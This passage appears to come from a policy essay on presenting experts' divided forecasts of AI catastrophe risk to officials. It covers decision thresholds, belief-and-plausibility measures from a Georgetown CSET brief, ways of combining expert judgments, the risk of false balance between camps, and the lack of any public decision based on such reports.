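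One reply is that the probabilities only need to be accurate enough to show which side of the threshold they fall on. With a threshold of 0.05%, the concerned camp's 20% could be hundreds of times too high and the camp would still favor acting. But the skeptics' 0.12% is only 2.4 times the threshold, and several skeptics said their own numbers could be off by much more than that.

Another reply is that a government also makes a judgment about the risk when it rejects a safeguard, even if it never states a number. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that restricting people requires a stronger justification than leaving them alone. They recommend policies that are compatible with a wide range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The joint statement largely follows this approach. It gives no guidance on expensive safeguards that would be worthwhile only if the risk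 were high, and the camps differ most on those safeguards.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) accepts that experts' judgments may be the best evidence available but objects to expressing them as a single probability. In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. "Belief" is the share of all six sides known to have a star, 1/6. "Plausibility" is the share that could have one, 4/6. Someone who judges only by the three sides seen would put the probability of a star at 1/3.

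For an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% between evidence for it, evidence against it and ignorance. Belief is the share for, and plausibility is everything except the share against. Lohn calculates probability by dividing the share for by the sum of the shares for and against. Using invented answers, he shows that the two camps' starting forecasts of 0.1% and 25% could both come from the same belief.

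| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

In this example, the camps agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it. Nobody knows whether the real camps are like this, because the study didn't include questions about it. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, and also ask separately how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

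The questions would take little effort to ask and could reveal a new kind of crux, but the answers wouldn't determine what officials should do. With a threshold of 5%, an official who used belief would do nothing, while one who used plausibility would act on either camp's answers. Choosing between belief and plausibility means deciding how cautious to be in the face of ignorance. Lohn expects some plausibility figures to be alarmingly large and to motivate more aggressive policies.

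Combining experts' beliefs is also difficult. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. If the remainder of each expert's answer represents ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If it represents evidence against a catastrophe, their combined belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the formula. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming and that experts have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities. He argues that the measures' main benefit is clearer communication, not greater accuracy.

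### False balance and convenient camps

A report on two camps can make a fringe view look like half of the field. In Morgan and Keith's climate study, one of the 16 scientists expected almost no warming, and a chart with one curve for that scientist and one for the other 15 would have misrepresented the debate. The 2023 study of AI risk had 11 people in each camp because the researchers recruited them that way, so a headline saying experts are "evenly split" would be wrong.

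Reports can reduce this problem by stating how many people are in each camp and how the researchers found them. Bengio and colleagues give no numbers when they write that "some experts" think one thing and "others" another. This wording can still create false balance, because readers may assume that the groups are the same size.

Officials may also pick whichever camp supports what they already wanted to do, and the experiments on how readers choose advisers suggest that some would. A pooled estimate doesn't prevent this, since an official who dislikes a safeguard triggered at 5% can ask for the geometric mean of the two camps' forecasts, about 1.5%, instead of the arithmetic mean of about 10%. With separate camps, critics can at least see which forecast the official ignored. A rule could also require officials to publish their threshold, and the evidence that would change their decision,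 before they see the forecasts.

### Has any decision rested on these reports?

No government appears to have published an AI decision based on camps' forecasts, a ranked list of cruxes or a conditional tree. The two international assessments cite related studies but don't recommend policies. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 relied on tests of their own models rather than on cruxes that opposing experts had agreed on. California's guidance on sea-level rise is a closer example, because it told planners when to use a disputed extreme scenario. Forecasts may have influenced officials in private briefings, but without a public record nobody can check whether they improved the decisions.
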